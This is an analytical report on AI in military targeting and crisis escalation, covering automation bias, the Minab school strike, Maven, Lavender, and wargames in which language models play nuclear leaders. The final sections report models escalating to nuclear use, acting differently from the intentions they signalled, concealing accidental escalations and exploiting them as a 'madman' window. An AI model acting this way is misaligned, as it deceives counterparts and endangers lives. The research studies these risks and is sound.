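*Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a more realistic task and more experienced participants. According to Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a close replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. One of the researchers, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), reports that participants were more willing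 to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from the software. This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to AI, but weaker evidence that they would catch its mistakes, because a reviewer can distrust software in general without knowing which of its targets are wrong.

Civilian research supports the same conclusion. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker among experts doing tasks from their real work than among online workers doing unfamiliar tasks. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but did appear to make it more severe.

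These results suggest that automation bias is avoidable and that training may help. They are consistent with the Patriot case, where the Army had taught crews to trust the software. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* identifies users, technical design and organisations as sources of the bias, and a survey of individuals mostly misses the influence of organisations. The cadets also made only ten identifications each, whereas a reviewer in an air campaign might make hundreds in a shift, after weeks in which the software was usually right.

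### Safeguard or scapegoat

Armed forces present the human in the loop as a safeguard, but some critics think this person's main function is to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

The *Vincennes* case partly fits this description. When the inquiry's findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that blame had fallen on the sailors and not on Aegis. But the inquiry recommended no discipline, and the Secretary of Defense ordered the withdrawal of a letter of censure to the officer who had passed on the altitude reports. The inquiry also recommended changes to the displays, so it did not treat the shootdown purely as human error. Hawley is more critical of the institution in the Patriot case. He warns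 against blaming crews too much for doing what the Army had trained them to do, and traces their mistakes to decisions that engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

Human judgment can also prevent a disaster, as when Stanislav Petrov judged a Soviet warning of incoming missiles to be a false alarm in 1983. If reviewers miss three-quarters of wrong nominations, as in the earlier example of a hurried review, they still prevent a quarter of the wrongful strikes, though they may be blamed for the rest. How much protection they provide depends on *m*, the share of errors they miss, not on the share of targets they refuse. Reviewers might refuse only 1% of targets because the system makes few errors or because they check a bad system carelessly.

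*Human-controllable AI* (2025) draws on the theory that people are morally responsible for an action only if they had rational control over the decision that led to it. By this standard, if an army gives a lawyer 14 seconds to review each target, much of the blame for a mistake belongs to whoever set that pace. An investigator could establish this only if the unit had recorded how long each review took and what the lawyer saw.

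### Ways to make review real

Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the most effective designs against automation bias make people think critically about an output and verify it independently. For example, reviewers can record their own judgment of an image before they see the software's label, or a second reviewer can work from different evidence. If two reviewers each miss 25% of errors, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 6.25% of errors will get past both. If both rely on the same misleading information, they may miss nearly the same errors, and the second review adds almost nothing. The superior who approved the *Vincennes*'s attack relied on the same misleading information as the ship's crew.

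A forced delay helps only if people use it to get better information. On the *Vincennes*, the captain's adviser wanted to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away. The captain waited until it was about 10 miles away, but in that time he received the false reports that it was descending. A required check, such as having a second person read the altitude from the display, would probably have helped more than the delay.

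Delay is often impossible in missile defence, so people have to exercise control earlier, by deciding when and where the weapon may fire automatically. After the Patriot shootdowns, for example, the Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. Attacking a mobile launcher is a harder case, because a delay of several minutes might protect a family nearby or let the launcher escape and fire at someone else.

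Mixing deliberately wrong nominations in with real ones would test the reviewers directly. Software already tests airport security staff in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. The inquiry into the *Vincennes* shootdown suggested exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners, and the Defense Science Board later wanted Patriot training to include "unbriefed surprises".

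If a unit seeds 100 errors and its reviewers miss 30, the best estimate of the miss rate *m* is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 39%. This is precise enough to tell a careful review from one that misses three-quarters of errors. At 3,000 nominations a day, 100 seeded errors would add about 3% to a day's workload.

The seeded targets would have to resemble the software's real mistakes, or the test would overstate how well reviewers catch them. The system would also need to reliably block seeded targets from reaching a weapon, so exercises are a safer place to start than live operations. Someone outside the unit should probably run the test, because a commander whose reviewers did badly would have to add staff or approve fewer strikes.

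## What the record of AI-assisted strikes shows

No armed force has published how many errors its reviewers miss in a real campaign. Outsiders have to rely on evidence from individual strikes, leaked accounts and death counts. The best-documented case is the American attack on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran.

### The school at Minab

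Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school at about 10:45 in the morning, while children were in class. Early reports put the death toll at 165 or more in Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), 168 or more in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), and 175 or more in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Later counts were lower. According to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), Minab's prosecutor put the toll at 156, including 120 schoolchildren, and a UN-backed mission counted 157, including 123 children.

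The school building had once stood inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Livingstone cites an Amnesty International study of satellite images that dates the wall separating it from the base to between 2013 and 2016. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that the school also had its own entrance, a playground and sports markings, all visible from above years before the attack. US intelligence databases continued to list the site as military.

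In 2019, one analyst used a digital intelligence tool to flag the changes, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises. But the tool was not linked to the official database the US military uses to develop targets. The database continued to list the building as a naval facility for more than six years after the warning.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) passed the old data to US Central Command, which built a targeting package that included the school, according to a New York Times report relayed by Newswav. Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the agency, which may help explain why nobody corrected the entry (The New York Times, 2026). Officials told CNN that senior commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on possible Iranian targets for "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike (The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed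 intelligence review into Iran school strike*).

People should have had several chances to catch the mistake. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual procedure for a fixed site like this one. Central Command keeps a target list built up over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can request a pixel-by-pixel software comparison of old and new satellite pictures. It is unclear whether anyone requested one at Minab, and a reviewer who saw only the old information would have had little reason to.

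The role of Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting platform, is less certain. heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* cites reports that Maven took the wrong classification from the database. The Decoder cites earlier reports that the language model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says Claude does not create targets directly but helps to identify points of interest. These reports do not establish that AI proposed the school as a target. Asked whether AI had a role, Central Command declined to comment because of the pending investigation.

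The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to prevent such strikes. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, The Intercept (2026) reported in July. An evaluation by the Pentagon's inspector general, which The Intercept (2026) described in May, found that the department might not be complying with the civilian harm policy that federal law requires it to have. In the evaluation, officials at the Joint Staff and the combatant commands said the cuts increased the risk to US personnel and missions. Current and former staff told ProPublica that it was impossible to know whether a full team would have caught the error at Minab.

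### The inquiry, the UN mission and the officials

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, led by a general from outside Central Command. Most of what is publicly known about its findings comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg for a September report. According to Chennamkulath's summary, they described a chain of failures involving outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026) mentions satellite pictures that nobody had updated in time, and *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) adds staffing cuts. Despite that headline, AI was one of several factors the officials described. They had seen evidence that outsiders have not, but they may also have had an interest in how the blame was divided.

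Investigators from the UN-backed mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, Shalev reports. They concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building itself and had not hit it by accident while attacking the neighbouring base. They found "reasonable grounds to believe" that this was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (*UN Report* (2026)). This finding can be consistent with the Bloomberg account, because a crew can aim precisely at a building wrongly listed in an old record as a naval facility. The mission also accused the Iranian government of crimes against humanity, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, so it was not simply taking Tehran's side.

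An outdated record may explain the strike without excusing it. The law of war requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, and Human Rights Watch said the preliminary findings showed a violation that could not be "boiled down to a blameless mistake". The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that a gross failure to verify a target can itself be evidence of recklessness.

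American officials have said much less in public. President Trump first blamed Iran, without evidence. He later said he did not know enough about the strike and would accept the inquiry's results, according to Reuters (2026). Defense Secretary Hegseth said in March that the Pentagon was still investigating and that "we never target civilians". On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* notes that the Pentagon had still not accepted responsibility five months after the attack.

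The general submitted a first version of the report in April, and Central Command has kept it since, according to members of Congress cited by Egypt Independent. On 13 July, lawmakers demanded its release (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be released until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, though it had been nearly finished for months (Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). As of early December, the Pentagon had not published it.

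The delay may have mattered more inside the armed forces than outside. CNN's sources said Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with the service members involved and let only a few officers see them, although commanders still bombing Iran could have used the information. As of early July, nobody had ordered the DIA's usual full review of the intelligence behind the strike. One source said this review could not run alongside an independent inquiry. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a leaked DIA assessment contradicted the President's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites. Hegseth and the White House were angry with the agency's leaders, and its director lost the job.

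If CNN's sources are right, this is a clear modern case in which secrecy slowed the correction of an error. Other entries on the same target list could have been just as old, and the officers choosing the next day's targets could not read what the investigators had learned.

### What AI caused

The wrong target was nominated at Minab because people had failed to update a record, so the disagreement is about whether AI weakened the review.

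Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame human error. They say analysts overlooked changes in the satellite pictures and either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. An essay summarised in Briefly's *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* also points to the database. Old records have caused such a mistake without AI before, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. On this reading, a slower campaign using the same target list would also have hit the school, perhaps a few days later.

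The opposing argument is that speed and trust in the software removed the check that would have saved the school. It rests mainly on what Bloomberg's sources said about compressed timelines and reliance on AI, and on the ignored warnings. The number of targets makes it plausible. A thousand in a day is one every 86 seconds, and the reviewers who went over the list in the last two days had to cover all of them. Comparing the stored picture of the compound with a recent one might have taken minutes, but someone needed to have the time and think this target worth checking.

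The old record and the shortage of time may both have contributed, but the public evidence points more to the old record. The error had been there since at least 2019, so the military had years to check a fixed target before time ran short. Time pressure in the last 48 hours can explain why the final review failed, but it can't explain why the earlier reviews failed too.

AI could also have contributed by increasing the number of targets, even if it made no reviewer careless. If Central Command could have prepared only 100 targets for the first day, its planners might have left out a minor building at a naval base. But they might still have kept it, since Trump had made the Iranian navy a priority. The inquiry's file could settle much of this if it shows how the school got onto the first day's list, how long the last reviewers spent on it, and which pictures they opened.

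### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike cannot show whether AI makes such errors more common. Shabibi's before-and-after study of Somalia, described earlier, is the most direct public attempt to find out. It appeared in November 2026 on Airwars' site and as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). It found more strikes and more civilian deaths in the two years after Maven reached Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed. Katrina Manson's book on Maven dates the arrival to December 2017.

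Strikes were already rising when Maven arrived. *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2019) gives Africa Command's own figures of 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018, and Amnesty International said in 2019 that strikes had tripled since 2016. This fits the explanation that looser rules and lower-level approval, introduced shortly before Maven, drove much of the increase. Bot Mutiny notes that the use of private contractors also grew in this period.

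The share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians also rose, from about 9 out of 64 to about 31 out of 153. If the true risk per strike had not changed, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than a quarter of the time. The data are therefore compatible with Maven making each strike more dangerous or making no difference.

The civilian casualty counts are disputed. Airwars relies on public reports, many of them local. By early 2020, Africa Command had admitted to only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia, although it had internally tracked reports of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019 (The Intercept, 2020). The think tank New America put civilian casualties since 2017 at between two and 18, according to Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump's Secret War in Somalia* (2019). Africa Command argued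 that the militant group al-Shabaab used doctored footage and forced residents to make false claims. If local reporting became more thorough as the bombing grew, recorded deaths would rise faster than actual deaths and distort a before-and-after comparison. A constant bias would have little effect on that comparison.

Manson reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Somalia should have been easier for them, because developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and Manson writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high". This suggests that the military tried out immature software in a place where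 mistakes would put Somalis at risk but attract little attention.

### The strike at Barisha

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a labourer named Barakat home from their work at an olive press. Most American surveillance was aimed at the compound. According to Shabibi, citing Manson's book, Maven's software picked out the men's vehicle after human observers had missed it, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat lost an arm and both friends died. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that he and his friends were civilians harmed by mistake, and never released the results of a second review.

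If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and a human mistakenly judged the people in it to be a threat during a raid. But without Maven, the helicopter crews probably would not have known the vehicle was there. A test of the software would have counted this detection as a success, so accuracy figures for object recognition are a poor guide to how many civilians a force will kill. The public did not learn that AI had been involved until 2026, seven years after the men died.

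### Lavender and the Gospel

The most serious allegations about AI targeting concern Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Israel used an AI system called the Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the military's targeting software had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, compared with the 50 a year that analysts had once produced.

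Six Israeli intelligence officers described a second system, Lavender, to the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who published *"Lavender"* in +972 Magazine in April 2024. They said the software rated Gaza's residents by how closely they resembled known militants, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 men as suspects. Officers described spending about 20 seconds on each one before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. They used another program to detect when a marked man had gone home, and the air force often bombed him there. Two of the officers said commanders allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant.

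According to the officers, the military checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand, found that about 90% were linked to Hamas, and considered that good enough to begin wide use. If the sample was 300, the true error rate was probably between 7% and 14%. The claimed rate of 10% would mean 3,700 men were wrongly marked on a list of 37,000, though the air force did not bomb everyone on it. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could have gone through the whole list in about 206 hours.

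The error rate also leaves out most of the civilians who died in such strikes. The deaths of a targeted man's wife and children do not count as errors if he was correctly identified and the commander had accepted their deaths in advance. More accurate software would not have prevented these deaths, because policy permitted them.

The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was one, that Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Part of this denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, in which the officer in charge of AI at Israel's signals-intelligence unit described software that took a list of known militants and looked for others like them. The lecture is evidence that such a tool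 existed, but not that reviews took 20 seconds or that the error rate was 10%.

Later reporting has confirmed some of the surrounding facts. In December 2024 The New York Times reported, after interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians per strike. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed. The same month, The Washington Post reported that Israeli commanders had argued about the quality of intelligence from AI tools. In August 2025 The Guardian and +972 reported that a classified Israeli database listed 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of that May. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted about 53,000 dead. The figures, which the military disputed, suggest that a large majority of those killed were civilians, but they cover the whole war and do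 not show the effect of AI separately.

The reported review time remains the weakest part of the evidence. It comes from a few anonymous officers, who may have described the worst weeks or the worst units. Kahn and colleagues doubt that reviews typically took seconds. Logs from the targeting software would presumably show how long reviews took, but Israel has not published them.

### Evidence that AI reduces harm

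People make many targeting errors, and software can check more information than they can, which is why some people think AI protects civilians. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made the mistake at Minab, because a closer look at satellite pictures or even an internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

A program that searched public sources for every planned target would cost little and could run without slowing most strikes. If it flagged 5% of a list of 1,000 targets, reviewers would have 50 sites to examine closely instead of 1,000. But nobody has published figures on how many real schools such a program would find or miss. It also might not have prevented the error. A human analyst had already noted the change in 2019, but the information did not get from one database to the other, and software connected only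 to the official database might have missed it too.

Measurements of Maven itself are less encouraging. It identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. Image recognition has improved since then, so the current version may do better. Even at 60%, Maven could help analysts, because if the two made unrelated mistakes, at least one of them would identify about 94% of objects correctly. That would be a real gain for a force looking for families near a target, but a force looking only for more targets might end up with more cases like Barisha.

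Israel's military used software meant to limit harm by estimating how many civilians were in a building, partly from mobile-phone activity. But The New York Times found that officers often relied on a crude model based on phone use across the wider neighbourhood instead of watching the building itself. After an evacuation, a neighbourhood average can badly underestimate the number of people in a house where several families have taken shelter. The computer's low estimate could then make a commander more willing to strike.

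Suppliers make stronger claims than this evidence supports. Responding to Shabibi's study, a Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology "critical" to protecting civilians in war, but the remarks quoted by Bot Mutiny included no figures. The CNA research described earlier identifies kinds of error that AI might prevent. That is a good reason to build and test such tools, but the research does not measure the effects of fielded systems. It is plausible that some uses of AI-aided targeting have already reduced civilian deaths, but nobody has publicly demonstrated this for any war.

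### Why outsiders cannot compare error rates

Critics and supporters of military AI both need to compare strikes that used AI with similar strikes that did not, but nearly all the information needed for that comparison is secret.

| What the comparison needs | What outsiders have |
|---|---|
| Which strikes used AI, and for what | Occasional disclosures, often years later; the Pentagon classifies the number of strikes that Maven aided |
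| Who died in each strike | Counts by Airwars and others, which the military often disputes |
| Similar strikes without AI | In Somalia, only strikes from an earlier period under partly different rules |
| How long reviewers took and what they saw | Anonymous testimony from Israel; for Minab, leaks from an unpublished inquiry |

There have been enough strikes to test whether AI reduces the rate of wrongful ones. Detecting a fall from 1.5% to 0.75%, by the usual statistical standards, would take about 3,100 strikes with AI and 3,100 without, and the war in Iran alone involved 13,500. Researchers would also have to match the strikes by type, because commanders may use AI more for moving targets, which are harder, and a raw comparison would then make the software look worse than it is. If AI played some part in nearly every strike in Iran, the comparison group would have to come from an older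 war.

In some places, the US military now discloses less about its strikes. Africa Command has acknowledged 106 airstrikes in Somalia in 2026, but in 2025 it stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm (*US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026)), so nobody can check a study like Shabibi's against official casualty figures for the current campaign.

Congress can still get some casualty figures from the Pentagon. In a report that Congress requires by law, the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). If the Pentagon also had to state in that report whether software had proposed each target, outsiders could begin to compare strikes on software-proposed targets with other strikes, and an enemy would learn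 very little about how the software works.

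## How military AI could escalate a crisis

The strikes in Iran, Gaza and Somalia were part of wars that governments had already chosen to fight. In a crisis between nuclear-armed states, the larger fear is that a machine's mistake, or a hurried reaction to one, starts a war that neither government wants. No public evidence shows that AI has done this, and CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* observes that researchers have done little to test the claim that AI makes deterrence less stable. The available evidence comes from Cold War incidents, wargames and experiments in which language models play national leaders.

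### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

A conflict escalates when it becomes more violent or spreads. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 shows three ways this can happen.

Escalation is deliberate when leaders knowingly choose a more forceful step, as President Kennedy did when he ordered the US Navy to stop ships carrying weapons to Cuba. AI could make such choices easier, since a leader who sends drones puts no pilots at risk. But RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) says it is unclear how unmanned systems affect leaders' readiness to use force.

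Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but misjudges the effect on its adversary. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped small practice charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain thought war might have begun and wanted to ready the torpedo, until another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped to calm him.

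Accidental escalation results from an act that nobody in authority intended. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane collecting air samples near the North Pole lost its way and flew over Soviet territory. Soviet fighters tried to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off to protect it.

Escalation is accidental if an autonomous weapon malfunctions and fires, and inadvertent if the weapon works as ordered but the adversary mistakes its patrol for the start of an attack. Better testing could prevent the malfunction but would not stop governments from misjudging each other.

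### How a small incident could grow

Two rival navies might patrol a strait with uncrewed boats. If the software on one boat mistook a fishing vessel's radar for a missile's guidance signal and fired, the other navy's defensive software could fire back within seconds. Officers on each side would see on their screens an attack by the other, and their leaders would have to decide quickly whether anyone ordered the first shot.

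People need time to find mistakes. Suppose staff take eight minutes on average to show that an alarm is false, and are equally likely to succeed in any given minute if they have not already done so. The chance that they are still misled after *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/8). Leaders who can wait 15 minutes would still be misled when they decide about 15% of the time, compared with about 54% if they can wait only five. AI could shorten the time they have by speeding up an adversary's attack, or by making leaders fear that it has.

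Automated systems can also escalate by reacting to each other. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used software to price *The Making of a Fly*, a biology textbook. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the other at about 1.27 times its rival's. Each round of repricing therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and the higher one reached nearly $23.7 million before anyone stepped in. Both programs were working correctly, and each followed a rule that probably looked sensible to its owner.

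The same arithmetic applies to force. If one side answers every act with *r*₁ times the force it observed, and the other with *r*₂ times, then after *n* exchanges the force has changed by a factor of

(*r*₁ × *r*₂)^*n*.

If each side responds with 10% more force than the other just used, the fighting is 6.7 times as intense after each has responded ten times. If both respond with 10% less, it falls to about 12% of its original level. If one responds with 20% more and the other with 20% less, each exchange is 4% less intense than the last, so the fighting slowly dies down. Real forces do not follow such neat ratios, but a navy still cannot establish that its software is safe by testing only that software, because the result also depends on the rival's software, which is normally secret. People can escalate in the same way, but they usually take longer over each exchange, which gives someone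 a chance to ask where it is leading.

Restraint by one side can sometimes be enough. The Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution ran a tabletop wargame about collisions and escalation involving uncrewed craft. Breaking Defense reported that the participating experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols even if China refused to join or broke its word.

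The leaders in the imagined strait would also have to work out whether the first shot was ordered or caused by a malfunction. After the U-2 incident, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the intruder could easily have been taken for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy replied that the pilot had made a serious navigational error, and expressed his regret. A government whose autonomous boat had fired without orders would find it harder to explain the error. Its engineers might need weeks to learn what had happened, and it might refuse to share the boat's data because the data would reveal how the boat selects targets. The adversary would also know that a government could blame a deliberate attack on a software fault.

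### Signals of restraint

Leaders in a crisis communicate partly through what their forces do and refrain from doing. A captain might turn a ship away to show he does not want a fight, but software designed only to detect threats may still classify it as a hostile ship within range. An autonomous weapon may also be unable to send such a signal, because nobody programmed it to hold back in a way an adversary would recognise.

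Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND built their study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) around a wargame in which both AI and people took part in decisions during a conventional conflict. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems in order to show resolve. This signal is risky because an adversary may not be able to see the change, and giving a weapon more autonomy leaves less room to back down.

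Wong and colleagues concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. They also thought crewed systems might deter better than uncrewed ones, though allies and adversaries would not necessarily see a switch to uncrewed systems as a weaker commitment. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation adds that deterrence used to involve only people, but governments now have to consider how people and machines will deter each other and how machines will deter other machines.

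The RAND study was exploratory, and participants had to imagine how future machines would behave. It identifies ways a crisis could go wrong, but it cannot be used to estimate how likely they are.

### What human doubt contributed in 1980 and 1983

On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused a false alarm. Screens at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two missiles coming from Soviet submarines, and seconds later they showed more. The duty officer sent bomber crews to their aircraft and had them start the engines. But the air-defence headquarters in Colorado, which received the satellite and radar data, told him that its sensors had detected no launches. The numbers kept changing, and screens at different command posts showed different attacks. The chip had been replacing zeros with 2s in the messages that gave the number of missiles.

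The officers had good reasons for doubt because they could check the screens against the sensors and had experience of false alarms. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated for the Senate and found that in 18 months the warning system had produced 147 false alarms serious enough to need evaluation, about two a week, and four more that led to a higher alert.

Stanislav Petrov had less evidence when he reported that the Soviet warning of September 1983 was false. Ground radars could not yet confirm or rule out an attack because any missiles would still have been out of range. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and had faults. He later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even.

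A different report from Petrov might not have led to war, because his superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch, and they could have waited for the radars. If the attack had been real, his doubt would also have lost the Soviet Union valuable minutes. Still, he considered what an American leader would plausibly do, which the warning system could not do.

Modern software could make some of the checks that people made in 1980, such as comparing the screens with the original sensor data. A language model might even flag a launch of five missiles as odd for a first strike. But it is much harder to establish when such a system would be right. For example, a program that labelled every warning false would have been right every time in those 18 months but useless in a real attack.

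### Early experiments with language models

An AI system can affect a crisis without controlling any weapon. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts brought together by RAND worried that commanders might launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants that had been given wrong information. Language models have made this worry more concrete.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which five models each ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five escalated, often suddenly, and tended to build up their armed forces. Nuclear attacks were very rare except with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. That model wrote "We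 have it! Let's use it" to justify one nuclear attack, and such attacks made up about 7% of its actions.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared three OpenAI models with 214 national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis near Taiwan. Partway through, an AI-enabled American weapon misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 ten and GPT-4o nine. The two newer models were more willing than the experts to use the AI weapon for automated targeting, but all three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did. The models' simulated discussions were unrealistically harmonious, and describing every player as a pacifist or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference.

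### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a longer and more elaborate game. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against itself. The 21 games took 329 turns in total and produced about 780,000 words of written reasoning.

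Each turn had several steps.

1. Each model assessed the situation, its rival's credibility and its own judgement.
2. It predicted what the rival would do next.
3. It announced an intention, called a signal, and separately chose an action, which could be different.
4. The game revealed both sides' actions at once. The side that had escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

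The models chose from 30 actions, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. They were given a description of each action but not its score. Whenever a model chose nuclear signalling or anything more severe, there was a 5–15% chance that an "accident" would replace its choice with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident was told it was unintended.

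At least one side crossed Payne's threshold for tactical nuclear use, a score of 450, in 95% of the games. The scale also places two threats above that threshold, at 850 and 950, so the count may include games in which a model threatened to destroy cities but did not fire a nuclear weapon. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases were accidents that pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the severe action it had selected. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

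Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. The win rates below leave out the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Games in which it crossed the nuclear-use threshold | Actions that matched its signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 64% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 79% | 50% |

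GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear-use threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its opponents had come to expect restraint and did not anticipate its escalation near the end. Claude generally did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but once it was choosing nuclear actions, it usually went further than it had said it would. An adversary that used either model's earlier behaviour to predict its later actions would have been badly misled.

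The deadline may not explain the whole change, because the scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming instructions. One told the models that the side that struck first would probably survive, and another said that "all options must be considered" to avoid national annihilation. The results show that GPT-5.2's restraint depended on its instructions, but the deadline's separate effect is unknown because Payne did not run the same scenario with and without one.

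Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, on a total of 46 turns. The game prompted models to consider telling their rivals about an accident, but none ever said that an escalation had been unintended. Some tried to exploit the accident instead. GPT-5.2 wrote that one of its accidents had opened a "'madman' window", because its opponent might now think it unpredictable. The rivals saw only the action and treated accidents as signs of aggression or bad character. A message like Kennedy's reply to Khrushchev would have helped, though a rival might not have believed it.

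### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Payne followed a few long games closely, whereas Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used many short questions in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. The researchers, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied which country had to decide and how alarming the wording was, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers.

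In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. The share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Using nuclear weapons accounted for less than 2% of any model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

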